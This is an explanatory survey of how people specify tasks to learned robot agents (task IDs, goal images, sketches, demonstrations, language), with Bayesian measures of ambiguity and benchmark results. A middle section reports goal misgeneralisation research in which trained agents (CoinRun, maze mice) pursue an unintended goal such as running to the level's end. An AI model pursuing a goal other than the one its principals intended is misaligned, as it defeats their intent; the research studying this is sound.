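# Ambiguity in how humans specify tasks to learned agents: task IDs, goal images, demonstrations and language

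## How a learned agent is told what to do, and how to measure what is left open

A learned agent is a program that acquires its behaviour from training data instead of from rules written by an engineer. Many such agents control robot arms, and a single agent can often do dozens of tasks, such as putting a sponge in a tray, wiping a table or standing a bottle upright. Telling the agent which task to do is called task specification. A person can specify a task with a number from a fixed list (a task ID), a picture of the desired result (a goal image), a demonstration or a sentence. Each of these forms is called a channel.

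A task specification rarely conveys everything the person has in mind. If someone shows a robot a blue cup going into the left bin, the robot can't tell from that alone whether the colour matters. The instruction "put the cups away" leaves out where they go. The robot has to fill such gaps from its training, from whatever else the person provides, or by asking.

Robots already work in industry and in some homes, each in a narrow role. In *The Task Specification Problem*, Agrawal (2022) concluded that the main obstacle to a general household robot is how people transfer their knowledge to robots, more than the learning algorithms or the hardware. This transfer includes the data people train a robot on as well as the commands they give it.

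### Policies and their task input

A policy is the learned function that maps what the agent observes to its next action. For a robot arm, the observation s is usually a camera image, sometimes with the joint angles added, and the action a is a small movement of the gripper. The policy runs in a loop. In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) ran theirs ten times a second, making well over a hundred decisions in one attempt at a task.

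A policy whose only input is the observation s can only do whatever is likely in the current scene. Task conditioning adds a second input, z, that describes the task. The policy becomes π(a | s, z), the probability of each action given the observation and the task. During an attempt, s changes at every step while z stays the same. Researchers commonly train such policies by behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning. They record demonstrations of many tasks, label each recording with its task's z, and train the network to give the recorded actions high probability. The network learns any connection between s, z and a that helps to predict those actions, and nothing in this procedure forces it to use z as the person specifying the task would.

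The form of z depends on the channel. A task ID normally enters as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the chosen task and 0 everywhere else. Sentences, images and demonstrations pass through an encoder, a network that turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Jang and colleagues used an encoder already trained on text to turn each sentence into 512 numbers, and trained a second encoder to turn videos of people doing the task into lists of the same length. Yu and Mooney (2022), in *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, tiled two or four frames of a demonstration into one picture and encoded that. A goal image is a single frame showing the finished state.

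These are interchangeable to the policy, which receives z as a list of numbers whatever its source. *MUTEX* (2023) took this furthest among the early systems, with one policy that accepts video demonstrations, goal images, and goal descriptions or instructions in text or speech, alone or combined. The channels convey quite different information, however. *Bridging Language and Action* (2024), a survey by Yao, Zhou and colleagues, matched images with arrangements of objects, videos with motion and the order of events, and language with abstract intent, relations, preferences and safety requirements.

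### Counting the tasks that still fit

Ambiguity means that more than one task fits what the person has given the agent. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, gave a definition for language models that also applies to robots. A request is ambiguous if the solutions that meet its stated requirements include all the solutions the person would accept and also some the person would not. Under this definition, if an arm can carry a cup to a bin along thousands of paths and the person would accept any of them, the choice of path does not make the request ambiguous.

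Whether an instruction to a robot is ambiguous also depends on the scene. "The cup" is unclear if there are two cups on the table. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) therefore counts an instruction as unambiguous when it picks out one target object, or one fixed set of objects, in the scene and its verb has no conflicting readings. "Deal with the cup" is ambiguous even when there is only one cup, because "deal with" could mean set it upright, move it or throw it away.

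Probability theory turns this into a quantity. Start with a set of possible tasks t and a prior P(t), the probability of each before the person has given any signal. Let x be the signal: a demonstration, a sentence, an image. The likelihood P(x | t) is the probability that a person who wants t would give that signal. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each task once the signal is in:

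P(t | x) = P(x | t) P(t) / Σ P(x | t′) P(t′), summed over all tasks t′

Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains:

H = −Σ P(t | x) log₂ P(t | x), summed over all tasks t

The entropy of N equally likely tasks is log₂ N bits, so it is 1 bit for two tasks, 2 bits for four, and 0 for one.

The likelihood is hard to specify because it requires a model of the person. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed one model for many kinds of signal, from demonstrations and sentences to switching the robot off. It treats the signal as a choice from a set of options, and a "grounding function" maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The probability that the person picks an option grows exponentially with the reward of that behaviour, at a rate β that represents how reliably the person chooses high-reward options. The posterior is over reward functions,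 which score every possible behaviour, and several reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

A robot can infer what a person wants from the instruction they gave and from the instructions they could have given but didn't. For example, "Do not go into the water" is consistent with a robot that never moves. But a person who wanted the robot to stay still could have said so, and a robot that takes this alternative into account will not just stay still.

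When there are two signals, and they are independent of each other given the task, their likelihoods multiply:

P(x₁, x₂ | t) = P(x₁ | t) P(x₂ | t)

For example, suppose a blue cup, a red cup, a blue bowl and a red bowl are on a table, with one bin to the left and another to the right. The person wants the robot to move the cups, the bowls, the blue things or the red things to either the left or the right bin. That makes eight possible tasks, and if all are equally likely, the robot starts with 3 bits of uncertainty.

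Now the person demonstrates by moving the blue cup to the left bin. Someone who wants the cups on the left could have shown this with either cup, so the likelihood of the demonstration is one half. For someone who wants the blue things on the left it is also one half, and for the other six tasks it is zero. Two tasks remain, equally likely. The same reckoning for two sentences, alone and after the demonstration, gives these results:

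| What the person gives | Tasks that still fit | Bits left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All eight | 3 |
| Demonstration: blue cup to the left | Cups left; blue things left | 1 |
| "Put the cups away" | Cups left; cups right | 1 |
| "Put them on the left" | Cups, bowls, blue things or red things, to the left | 2 |
| Demonstration and "Put the cups away" | Cups left | 0 |
| Demonstration and "Put them on the left" | Cups left; blue things left | 1 |

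The demonstration and "Put the cups away" are complementary: the demonstration settles the side, the sentence settles which objects, and together they leave one task. "Put them on the left" is redundant after the demonstration, because it settles only what the demonstration has already settled. It is not a useless sentence in general. By itself it removes a bit, and together with "Put the cups away" it would finish the job. Redundancy therefore belongs to a pair of signals and not to a channel as such. (The average amount that a second signal removes once the first is known has a name in information theory, conditional mutual information.)

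A robot can use the same arithmetic to choose its questions. Kobalczyk and colleagues showed that when all remaining candidates are equally likely, the best yes-or-no question splits them into equal halves. After the demonstration, "Do you mean the cups?" splits them this way, while "Do you mean the left bin?" gives the robot no new information. Jeon and colleagues let a robot choose among kinds of feedback on this principle and found that demonstrations were most useful early on, when little was known about the reward. Later, showing the person two behaviours and asking which was preferable worked better.

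The example assumes a flat prior and treats the demonstration and the sentence as independent signals. If people instead sort by kind of object three times as often as by colour, the odds after the demonstration are three to one in favour of the cups, and the entropy is about 0.8 bits instead of 1. A robot that always guesses "cups" will then look competent but be wrong for every user who sorts by colour. Independence fails when the person sees what the demonstration left open and chooses the sentence to clarify it, as people normally do. The outcome in the example would be the same, because a task ruled out by either signal stays ruled out, and independence affects only the relative weights of the remaining tasks. But real people make mistakes when they demonstrate and speak, so few likelihoods are exactly zero, and the result then depends on those weights.

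Researchers have computed such quantities for real robots. A system called PUnS, described in The Robot Report, used 30 human demonstrations of setting a table to produce a probability distribution over 25 candidate formulas for what the task required. The robot acted on that distribution without settling on one formula. The robot in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) keeps a similar distribution over what would count as success and updates it as camera images arrive, so looking around the room can resolve ambiguity in the instruction.

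Entropy can also describe a whole set of tests. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures how uncertain the task remains for someone who has seen only the starting scene. Its benchmark has 75 training tasks in six kinds of scene. Four of the scenes allow 16 tasks each, one allows 7 and one allows 4. The average uncertainty is 3.782 bits, equivalent to about 14 equally likely tasks. For LIBERO, an earlier robot benchmark, the figure is 0.880 bits, equivalent to fewer than two tasks, so the starting scene largely determines the task and leaves little for the instruction to add.

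### Three failures that share a name

Work on robots often uses "ambiguity" for several different problems. In discussing the limits of language, for example, Yu and Mooney list as issues of ambiguity that people describe similar tasks in very different words, skip steps that seem like common sense, and mention irrelevant details. Only skipping steps creates ambiguity in the sense defined above.

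Irrelevant detail is a form of over-specification, in which the channel fixes details the person does not care about and the agent cannot tell which they are. Demonstrations and images do this unavoidably. For example, a demonstration of putting a cup into a bin also shows a particular path, speed and resting place. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, contrast natural language, which they call imprecise and ambiguous, with end-user programming, in which a non-expert builds the robot's routine directly and can easily fix too much. It is useful to distinguish over-specification from ambiguity because they need different remedies, although the Bayesian account could cover both by adding tasks such as "cups to the left along exactly this path". Adding detail resolves ambiguity but tends to make over-specification worse. Contrasting examples help with over-specification. Batra, Chang and colleagues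 (2020), in *Rearrangement*, suggested letting a robot explore a room in both desired and undesired states so that it can learn which differences matter.

The variety of wording is a problem of grounding, the agent's ability to connect a word, image or number to the things and actions it stands for. A sentence may be unambiguous to any human listener, and the robot may still fail to link "crockery" to the plates. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the robot then has a faulty grounding function, and Bayes' rule will lead it to a wrong task with full confidence, so its entropy can be zero while it is mistaken. Conversely, Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that a model may give widely varying answers to a perfectly clear request because the request is too hard for it. An agent's uncertainty is therefore poor evidence that the person was unclear.

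*A Few Words Go a Long Way* shows all three problems in one small experiment with π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model that takes camera images and text and outputs actions.

The ablation in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) kept the target object in one place and varied only the instruction for putting a red apple in a pan. The model was sensitive to instructions that gave too little detail, gave too much, or were worded differently. When told "Put the apple away", it moved the arm at random and did not reach for the apple. Ambiguity cannot fully explain this, since the instruction leaves the destination open but names the apple. The paper labels another test instruction, "Relocate the fruit so that it sits on the pan", as "ambiguity". If the apple is the only fruit in view, that instruction fits only one task, and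 failing it would be a grounding failure.

A low success rate by itself does not show which of these occurred, or whether any did, because a robot can also understand the task and drop the cup. To find out, an experimenter has to hold something fixed. Jang and colleagues kept the training tasks the same and changed how they specified them. Their robot succeeded 42% of the time with one-hot task IDs, 40% with sentences, and 24% with videos of people. A one-hot ID for a task in the training set leaves nothing open, so the 58% of attempts that failed with it were failures of control, not ambiguity. Success was only 2 points lower with sentences. It was 18 points lower with videos, but the comparison cannot show whether the videos were ambiguous or the encoder processed them badly. For this robot, at least, clearer commands would not have helped much, which counts against reading Agrawal's claim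 as one about commands alone.

Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction*, got the opposite result by removing the ambiguity and leaving the rest of the task to the robot. Their system detects ambiguous instructions and resolves them in conversation with the user. It raised average success on real robots from 69.6% to 97.1%, eliminating about nine in ten of the earlier failures. The system is designed for ambiguous instructions, so that proportion may not hold for everyday ones.

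A third method is to score the choice and the movement separately. Guo and colleagues give each attempt an Intent Score, for going after the right object, place or action, and an Execution Score, for physically completing each step. They argue that measuring only final success can penalise a policy that chose correctly but failed in execution, and reward one that reached the right end state by the wrong steps. On instructions with simple logic ("first A, then B", "not A"), in arrangements like those in training, two models completed similar shares of the tasks, 34.1% for GR00T N1.6 and 39.3% for X-VLA. GR00T scored 57.8% on intent and 38.2% on execution, while X-VLA scored 38.5% and 34.9%. GR00T often chose correctly but then failed to complete the movement, whereas X-VLA mostly made the wrong choice. Because Guo and colleagues worded their instructions to be clear, the wrong choices suggest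 a problem with grounding rather than ambiguity. With vaguer instructions, either could cause the same low Intent Score.

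## Task numbers: multi-task robots trained on one-hot identifiers

A task ID is the simplest way to tell a robot which of its tasks to do. If the robot has 12 equally likely tasks, the ID removes all log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits of uncertainty about which one the person wants. But a task outside this set has no ID, and the behaviour the robot learned for a task may differ from what the person had in mind.

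### Twelve tasks on seven robots

In *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) trained one policy to do 12 tasks, using seven robot arms at Google. One task was to lift any object from a bin. Seven were to lift a particular object, such as a plastic carrot or sausage, and four were to place an object on a divided plate, either anywhere or in a given section. The robots collected nearly 800,000 attempts over 16 months.

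The robots learned the policy through reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives a reward for good results. Here the reward came from a success detector, a separate network that used camera images from the end of an attempt to estimate the probability that the robot had done each task. The attempt then earned a reward of 1 or 0 for each task. To define a task, a person filmed examples of the finished state along with near misses, such as an object lying next to the plate. This took about 30 minutes per task. People later labelled more images from the robots' attempts, for a total of about 5,000 per task.

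"Place on the plate" therefore meant whatever the detector accepted. Since the detector checked only the outcome, every path to the plate earned the same reward, and the robot did not pick up a demonstrator's incidental path and speed. This avoids one kind of over-specification, but it rules out tasks that depend on how the robot moves, such as carrying a cup without tilting it. On images from a robot that had supplied none of its training data, the detector missed 0% to 10% of successes, depending on the task, and wrongly accepted at most 2% of failures. It was weaker at telling some tasks apart, and counted 9% of the outcomes of other tasks as lifting the milk.

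The bins held objects for many tasks at once, so the camera image could not show which task the robot should do. The ID supplied that information. Seven convolutional layers turned the image into a grid of features. The ID, a candidate action and the state of the gripper went through fully connected layers, and the network added the result to every position in the grid. Further layers turned the sum into a number between 0 and 1, in effect the chance that this action would lead to success at this task. Kalashnikov and colleagues also tried giving each task its own output layers, which lowered performance on almost every task.

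In 100 attempts per task, the robots succeeded 58% of the time on average. Success rates ranged from 89% for lifting any object to 29% for lifting the box. The amount of data explains part of this range, since the data had 635,000 attempts at lifting any object and about 6,000 at lifting the box. But it can't explain the whole range, because the robots succeeded 87% of the time at placing an object in the bottom section of the plate, a task with only 5,000 attempts in the data.

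An attempt at one task also provided data for others. Lifting the carrot, for example, is a success at "lift anything" and a failure at "lift the banana". A policy trained only to lift the sausage, on 12,000 successes and 4,600 failures, succeeded 3% of the time. The 12-task policy succeeded 39% of the time with the same successes and a much larger set of failures from other tasks, often good grasps of the wrong object. Training on 12 tasks at once may account for some of the gain, but it makes sense that the failures helped, because a successful sausage lift fits both "lift the sausage" and "lift something", and the policy can only learn the difference from failures with other objects.

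The team later added two tasks, lifting a cloth and covering an object with it. None of the earlier attempts counted as a success at either, so each task needed a new success detector and new data. After 11,000 attempts at lifting and 3,000 at covering, the robots succeeded 70% and 44% of the time. A policy trained on the new tasks alone reached 33% and 5%. Experience with the old tasks helped, but the robots could not use a new ID number until they had practised the task it stood for.

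### Why a new number carries no information

The first layer that receives a one-hot vector multiplies it by a matrix of weights, and this selects one column of the matrix. Take a layer with two units and a robot with three tasks. If the rows of the matrix W are (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3, −0.4), then the ID for task 2 gives:

W × (0, 1, 0) = (−0.5, 0.3)

This is the second column of W. The other two columns have no effect.

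Researchers often join the ID to the observation. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026), for example, joined 39 numbers describing a simulated robot and its surroundings to a 10-digit one-hot ID, for an input of 49 numbers. With s for the observation, z for the ID and b for a constant, the first layer then computes:

h = Wₛ s + W_z z + b

For task k, W_z z is column k of W_z, so at this layer the ID only adds the same list of numbers at every step of the attempt. Later layers can turn the small difference between two tasks' lists into completely different behaviour, which is why one-hot IDs separate known tasks so well.

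Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. If δ is the gradient of the error with respect to h, the gradient with respect to W_z is δzᵀ, which is zero outside column k. Training on task k therefore changes column k and the weights that all tasks share, but no other column. If an engineer reserves a column for a task that never occurs in training, that column keeps its random starting values. Some training methods also shrink all weights towards zero, but this adds no information about the task. A robot given the unused ID will still move, because the shared weights produce some action for any input, but the ID has no learned connection to the new task.

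The vectors also carry no information about how similar tasks are. Any two one-hot vectors are the same distance apart, √2, so the ID for lifting a carrot is no closer to the one for lifting a banana than to the one for using a plate. Training can make the columns of similar tasks alike, but only for tasks in the training data. In *Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues also objected that designers must fix such codes before training and cannot change them after deployment, and that the codes may be unable to express which object the user means or how the robot should act on it. An engineer can enlarge the matrix and train again, which a user at home cannot do.

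### Numbers compared with sentences on Meta-World

Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, has become a standard test for policies with one-hot IDs. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) defines two settings with these IDs, MT10 and MT50, in which one policy learns 10 or 50 tasks, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg. The score is the average success rate on the training tasks, with no separate test tasks, so it does not measure how a policy responds to a new ID.

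The positions of objects and targets vary within each task. In the standard multi-task setting, the observation includes the target's coordinates, so the robot gets the kind of task from the ID and the place from the coordinates. *To Retain or to Adapt?* set the coordinates to zero. In a task like "reach", where the target is only a point in space, the ID then doesn't specify the destination unless the target is always in the same place.

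In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that the benchmark's reward functions had been changed without documentation. The reward for picking up and placing an object peaked at around 1,200 in the old version and 10 in the new one, yet papers had compared scores across the two versions as if they were the same. One method, PaCo, had a published score of 85.4% on MT10, but McLean and colleagues measured 26.2% with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones. Readers could not tell from a task's name or its place in the ID vector which reward a researcher had used. The revised benchmark lets researchers choose either version of the rewards, and adds a 25-task setting and custom sets of tasks.

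In *LANCON-LEARN*, Silva, Moorman and colleagues (2021) compared one-hot IDs with language on the ten MT10 tasks. They wrote five sentences for each task and trained an encoder on top of pretrained word embeddings. They also tried BERT, a pretrained language model, and random embeddings, which have no initial meaning. They trained each version once by imitating a trained agent and once by reinforcement learning, then tested all of them on six tasks absent from training. The table gives the success rates, averaged over the tasks in each group.

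| Task input | Imitation: training tasks | Imitation: unseen tasks | Reinforcement: training tasks | Reinforcement: unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanCon-Learn's language encoder | 66.0% | 71.0% | 38.1% | 49.2% |
| One-hot ID | 58.9% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 14.8% |
| Random embedding | 49.3% | 29.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| BERT | 41.9% | 36.7% | 35.2% | 34.2% |

On the training tasks, language had a modest advantage in imitation and almost none in reinforcement learning. Similarly, the robot of Jang and colleagues did about equally well with one-hot IDs and sentences. (Yu and Mooney also ran one-hot baselines, on 300 pick-and-place tasks.) Network design mattered more than the choice between IDs and language. When Silva and colleagues joined the task input to the observation in an ordinary network, reinforcement learning reached 8% with one-hot IDs and 0% with their language encoder. The results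 in the table come from a network in which the task input controls how much each of several modules contributes.

The language encoder did far better on unseen tasks. The agents with one-hot IDs and random embeddings treated every unseen task as pressing a button, as might be expected when an input has no learned meaning and the shared weights determine the behaviour. This also explains why, after imitation learning, the one-hot agent succeeded 100% of the time at pressing the button on a coffee machine and 0% at pushing a puck past an obstacle. Its 34% average on unseen tasks therefore overstates its ability to distinguish between them.

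The advantage of language is limited here. Silva and colleagues chose unseen tasks that used skills from training, and BERT's results show that training an encoder on a lot of text is not enough by itself. In imitation learning, BERT was only slightly ahead of one-hot IDs on unseen tasks and well behind them on the training tasks.

### The coin and the end of the level

An ID gets its entire meaning from the reward or data paired with it in training. If two tasks would give the same rewards throughout training, the ID could stand for either. The clearest example is a video game with only one task, where the agent needs no ID because it would always be the same.

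*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the intended one. This happened even though the reward function was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment as its example of the problem.

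The failure can be hard to see from success rates alone. A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment and found that the agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way to the end. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

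Langosco and colleagues also examined what the agent had learned instead of "reach the coin". Their training method uses two connected networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall in all 114 cases where it got there. The same training had therefore taught the critic to value reaching the wall and the actor to move right.

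Bayes' rule shows why more levels of the same kind would not have helped. Let C be the task "reach the coin", E the task "go to the end of the level", and D the training data:

P(C | D) / P(E | D) = [P(D | C) / P(D | E)] × [P(C) / P(E)]

If the coin is always at the end, the data fit both tasks equally well. The first ratio on the right is 1 whether there is one level or 100,000, so the prior alone determines the result. For a neural network, the prior reflects which behaviour is easier to learn, and moving right appears to be easier than finding a coin. Adding task IDs would not change this, because if a designer gave C and E separate numbers and trained both on these levels, the two columns would receive the same kind of updates, and nothing would push them towards different behaviour.

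Including training levels where the two tasks require different behavior does help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result with less variation in position. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could also handle coins elsewhere. The near misses that people filmed for MT-Opt serve the same purpose, as does changing the lighting, objects and background between videos. Yu and colleagues varied positions in Meta-World for a related reason. With fixed positions, a policy could learn to identify doors and drawers by their location alone.

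A small share of such levels is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in simple mazes where a mouse must find cheese that is usually in one corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. A game with keys and chests needed a similar share, while about 1% was enough when the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese.

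Their explanation is that training finds only approximately optimal policies. Suppose each level is worth at most 1 point and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. If training stops improving once a policy is within 0.01 of the best, it may settle on this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this can happen in general, but did not predict which policy a given network will learn. The Bayesian picture is too optimistic here, because an ideal reasoner could rule out the corner after a single level with the cheese elsewhere, while a network needs enough of these levels to affect its average reward.

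They therefore tested methods that choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward and what the agent actually gets. A level where the mouse ends up in an empty corner has high regret, so levels like it come up more often in training. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were informative, and some worked with fewer, but they still failed when informative levels were too rare. In the game with keys and chests, one method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible reward badly. The approach also assumes that the reward is right in the unusual levels, so someone must have decided in advance that the coin matters and the end of the level doesn't.

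If training never separates two readings, it is hard to know which one an agent will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. However, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran a much larger set of maze experiments, with 108 agents and 276 pairs of objects, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. In about 90% of pairs, a single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often.

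Earlier training also affected which features an agent relied on. When Brown and Young trained an agent on one object and then on another, it kept some preference for the first object's features, even if the second had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent relied on it more and learned less about the second object's new features. Brown and Young's agents had no task IDs, but the same could happen when engineers add a task number to a robot that has already learned other tasks, as Kalashnikov and colleagues did with the cloth.

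## Goal images and sketches: one robot policy given pictures or words

A goal image can specify an arrangement that never occurred in training, which a task ID cannot do, and it can replace several sentences about where things go. Goal images are also easy to collect for training, because every recorded demonstration already contains one.

### The last frame as the goal

Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *RT-Sketch*, started from robot recordings labelled with sentences and relabelled them with pictures. The method is called hindsight relabelling. Each recording has an instruction i and, for every step t up to the last step T, a camera image o and an action a:

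i, (o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (o_T, a_T)

The researchers discard i and use the last image, o_T, as the goal g. They then train the policy to maximise

Σ log π(aₜ | g, o₁, …, oₜ), summed over all steps of all recordings

This is ordinary behavioural cloning with g as the task input z, except that the policy also receives earlier camera images (in practice, the last six). "Hindsight" refers to the label, which describes what the robot did, regardless of what anyone had asked for. If a can ends up next to an apple, the recording becomes an example of how to reach exactly that arrangement.

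With this method, the goal image in training always comes from the same room as the attempt, with the same background and nearly the same lighting, and any object the robot didn't move is in the same place. The data therefore fit "put the can here" and "make the whole picture match" equally well, much as the CoinRun data fit both "reach the coin" and "go to the end of the level".

*Attacca* (2026) addresses this problem for agents in a video game. If the goal image comes from the agent's own world, the agent can match the surrounding terrain instead of finding the target. The researchers therefore paired each recording with a picture of the same kind of target in a different world, so that only the target's appearance was useful. They tested the agent on mining a diamond and hunting a cow, using goal images with four different backgrounds. It succeeded in 68% to 96% of attempts, depending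 on the image, while ROCKET-2, an earlier agent, succeeded in 8% to 28%. The goal images may not explain the whole gap, because the two agents are different.

### What a picture leaves open and what it fixes

Batra and colleagues define a task by a set of acceptable final states. A goal image shows only one of these states. The image is ambiguous if the person who gave it would reject other states that look the same in the picture, and over-specified if they would accept states that look different.

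A goal image is ambiguous when an object is out of view, because that object could be in any of several places. Batra and colleagues add that a picture may not be able to show that one object belongs inside another. They suggest using a series of images instead, taken from camera positions chosen to show what a single picture would miss.

In the cups and bowls example, a photograph of the finished table with both cups in the left bin and both bowls still on the table fits only one of the eight tasks. But if the bins are deep and the camera is low, the photograph shows two bowls and no cups. "Cups left" and "cups right" both fit, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as after the sentence "Put the cups away". Adding "Put them on the left" would identify the task.

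A goal image also doesn't show the order in which the robot should do things, or how it should do them. A photograph of a laid table looks the same whether the robot placed the plate or the fork first, and whether or not it spilled some water and wiped it up.

At the same time, the photograph over-specifies the task by fixing the lighting, the background and the exact position of every bowl.

Goal images are also hard to obtain, because someone usually has to do the task before they can photograph the desired result in the robot's own surroundings. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* that this defeats the purpose of having a robot.

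*Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (Bui, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies for a robot arm that had to push a block to a given spot, push two blocks together, or separate one block from a cluster. One policy received a photograph of the final state, which a person had produced by doing the task. The other received two points clicked on the camera image and a one-hot label for the kind of push. In 20 attempts at each task, the photograph policy succeeded 60% of the time at moving, 60% at grouping and 30% at separating, and the clicked-point policy succeeded 85%, 70% and 65% of the time. With three blocks on the table, the photograph policy succeeded in 40% of 10 attempts at both moving and grouping, and the clicked-point policy in 70%.

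Bui and colleagues suspect that the person making the photograph often nudged neighbouring blocks and that the policy responded to these accidental shifts, which would be a clear case of over-specification. This can't be the whole explanation, because the first test of moving a block had only one block on the table, and the photograph policy still had five fewer successes in 20 attempts. The one-hot label may also have helped, since the photograph policy had to infer the kind of push from the picture.

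### Words, photographs and sketches on the same robot

Sundaresan and colleagues compared three ways of specifying a task, using about 80,000 recordings of people operating a robot remotely. RT-1, an existing policy, took sentences, while RT-Goal-Image took photographs of the desired scene and RT-Sketch took line drawings of it. The three networks were the same except that RT-1 had a separate input for text, whereas the two picture policies stacked the goal picture on top of the recent camera images.

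Drawing 80,000 sketches by hand was impractical, so the researchers trained a second network to turn photographs into sketches. It learned first from 1,000 internet images with five drawings each, and then from 500 final frames that the researchers had traced. For the internet images, part of the training penalty counted only the drawing closest to the network's output, because a scene can be sketched well in many ways. The network then produced a goal sketch for every recording.

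The tests covered six skills, such as moving one object near another or opening a drawer, with 15 scenarios per skill. For each scenario, the researchers arranged the objects as they should end up and recorded that goal as a photograph, a sentence and a sketch. An operator then returned the objects to the same starting position for each policy.

The researchers measured the results in two ways. First, a person marked the centre of the moved object in the goal photograph and in the frame of the attempt that best matched it. The error was the distance between the two points in pixels. Second, 62 people rated videos of the attempts from 1 to 7 on whether the robot had done what the sentence described and whether it had matched the goal picture. According to the revised *RT-Sketch* paper, the raters did not know which policy they were watching. The pixel error did not reflect any damage the robot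 did after the best-matching frame, so the researchers also counted attempts with excessive retrying, in which the robot kept adjusting the scene and often made it worse.

| Test | Error: language | Error: sketch | Error: goal image | Retrying: language | Retrying: sketch | Retrying: goal image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move near | 5.43 | 3.49 | 3.89 | 0% | 6% | 33% |
| Pick from drawer | 5.69 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 0% | 13% | 20% |
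| Open drawer | 4.51 | 3.34 | 4.98 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Close drawer | 2.69 | 3.02 | 3.71 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Knock over | 7.39 | 5.36 | 5.63 | 0% | 13% | 40% |
| Place upright | 7.84 | 5.08 | 4.18 | 6% | 0% | 27% |
| Move near, with extra objects | – | 4.78 | 7.95 | – | 13% | 67% |
| Ambiguous language | 8.03 | 4.45 | – | 40% | 13% | – |

On the six ordinary skills, sketches and photographs led to errors of similar size. The largest difference was 1.64 pixels, while results for a single skill typically varied by 1 to 3 pixels between attempts. Language had the largest error on four of the six skills, but the comparison is unfair because error is measured from the one final position in the photograph, which RT-1 never saw. An instruction such as "move the can near the apple" allows many final positions. The raters gave all three policies high marks for nearly every skill.

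Retrying shows over-specification more directly. RT-Goal-Image retried in every skill, including in 40% of attempts at knocking an object over, while RT-1 almost never retried on these skills. Sundaresan and colleagues attribute RT-Goal-Image's retrying to the policy attending to pixel-level detail and trying to match the photograph exactly.

One person drew the sketches by tracing photographs of the goal, so someone had to arrange the scene first. When people drew freehand on a blank canvas, with the photograph beside it, the error for moving one object near another rose from 3.49 to 7.21 pixels, above the 5.43 for language. There were only five such attempts, but freehand drawing is closer to what a user at home would do. Tracings by six other people worked about as well as the originals.

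Sketches can also be ambiguous. RT-Sketch sometimes moved the wrong object to the right place, for example an orange to the spot next to a green can. The researchers suspect flaws in the machine-made training sketches, but another possible cause is that a plain outline of a round fruit could depict either an apple or an orange. If any fruit will do, this vagueness is an advantage over a photograph, which always shows a particular fruit.

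### Extra objects on the counter

To test robustness, the researchers repeated the 15 "move near" scenarios with five to nine extra objects on the counter. The error was 4.78 pixels with sketches and 7.95 with photographs. Excessive retrying occurred in 13% of attempts with sketches and 67% with photographs. Raters also scored RT-Sketch about 1.5 times as high as the photograph-based policy for doing the right task.

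Since the researchers reused old scenarios and added the objects afterwards, the goal pictures presumably showed none of them. An object missing from a photograph is stronger evidence about the task than an object missing from a sketch. Suppose task A is to move a can next to an apple and leave a stray bag of crisps alone, while task B is to move the can and clear the bag away. The goal picture shows no bag. An accurate photograph of the result of A would include it, so P(photograph | A) = 0 and only B fits, however unlikely B was beforehand. But people often leave things out of sketches. If they omit an irrelevant object four times in five, P(sketch | A) = 0.8 and P(sketch | B) = 1. By Bayes' rule, if A was nine times as likely as B before the sketch, it is still about seven times as likely afterwards.

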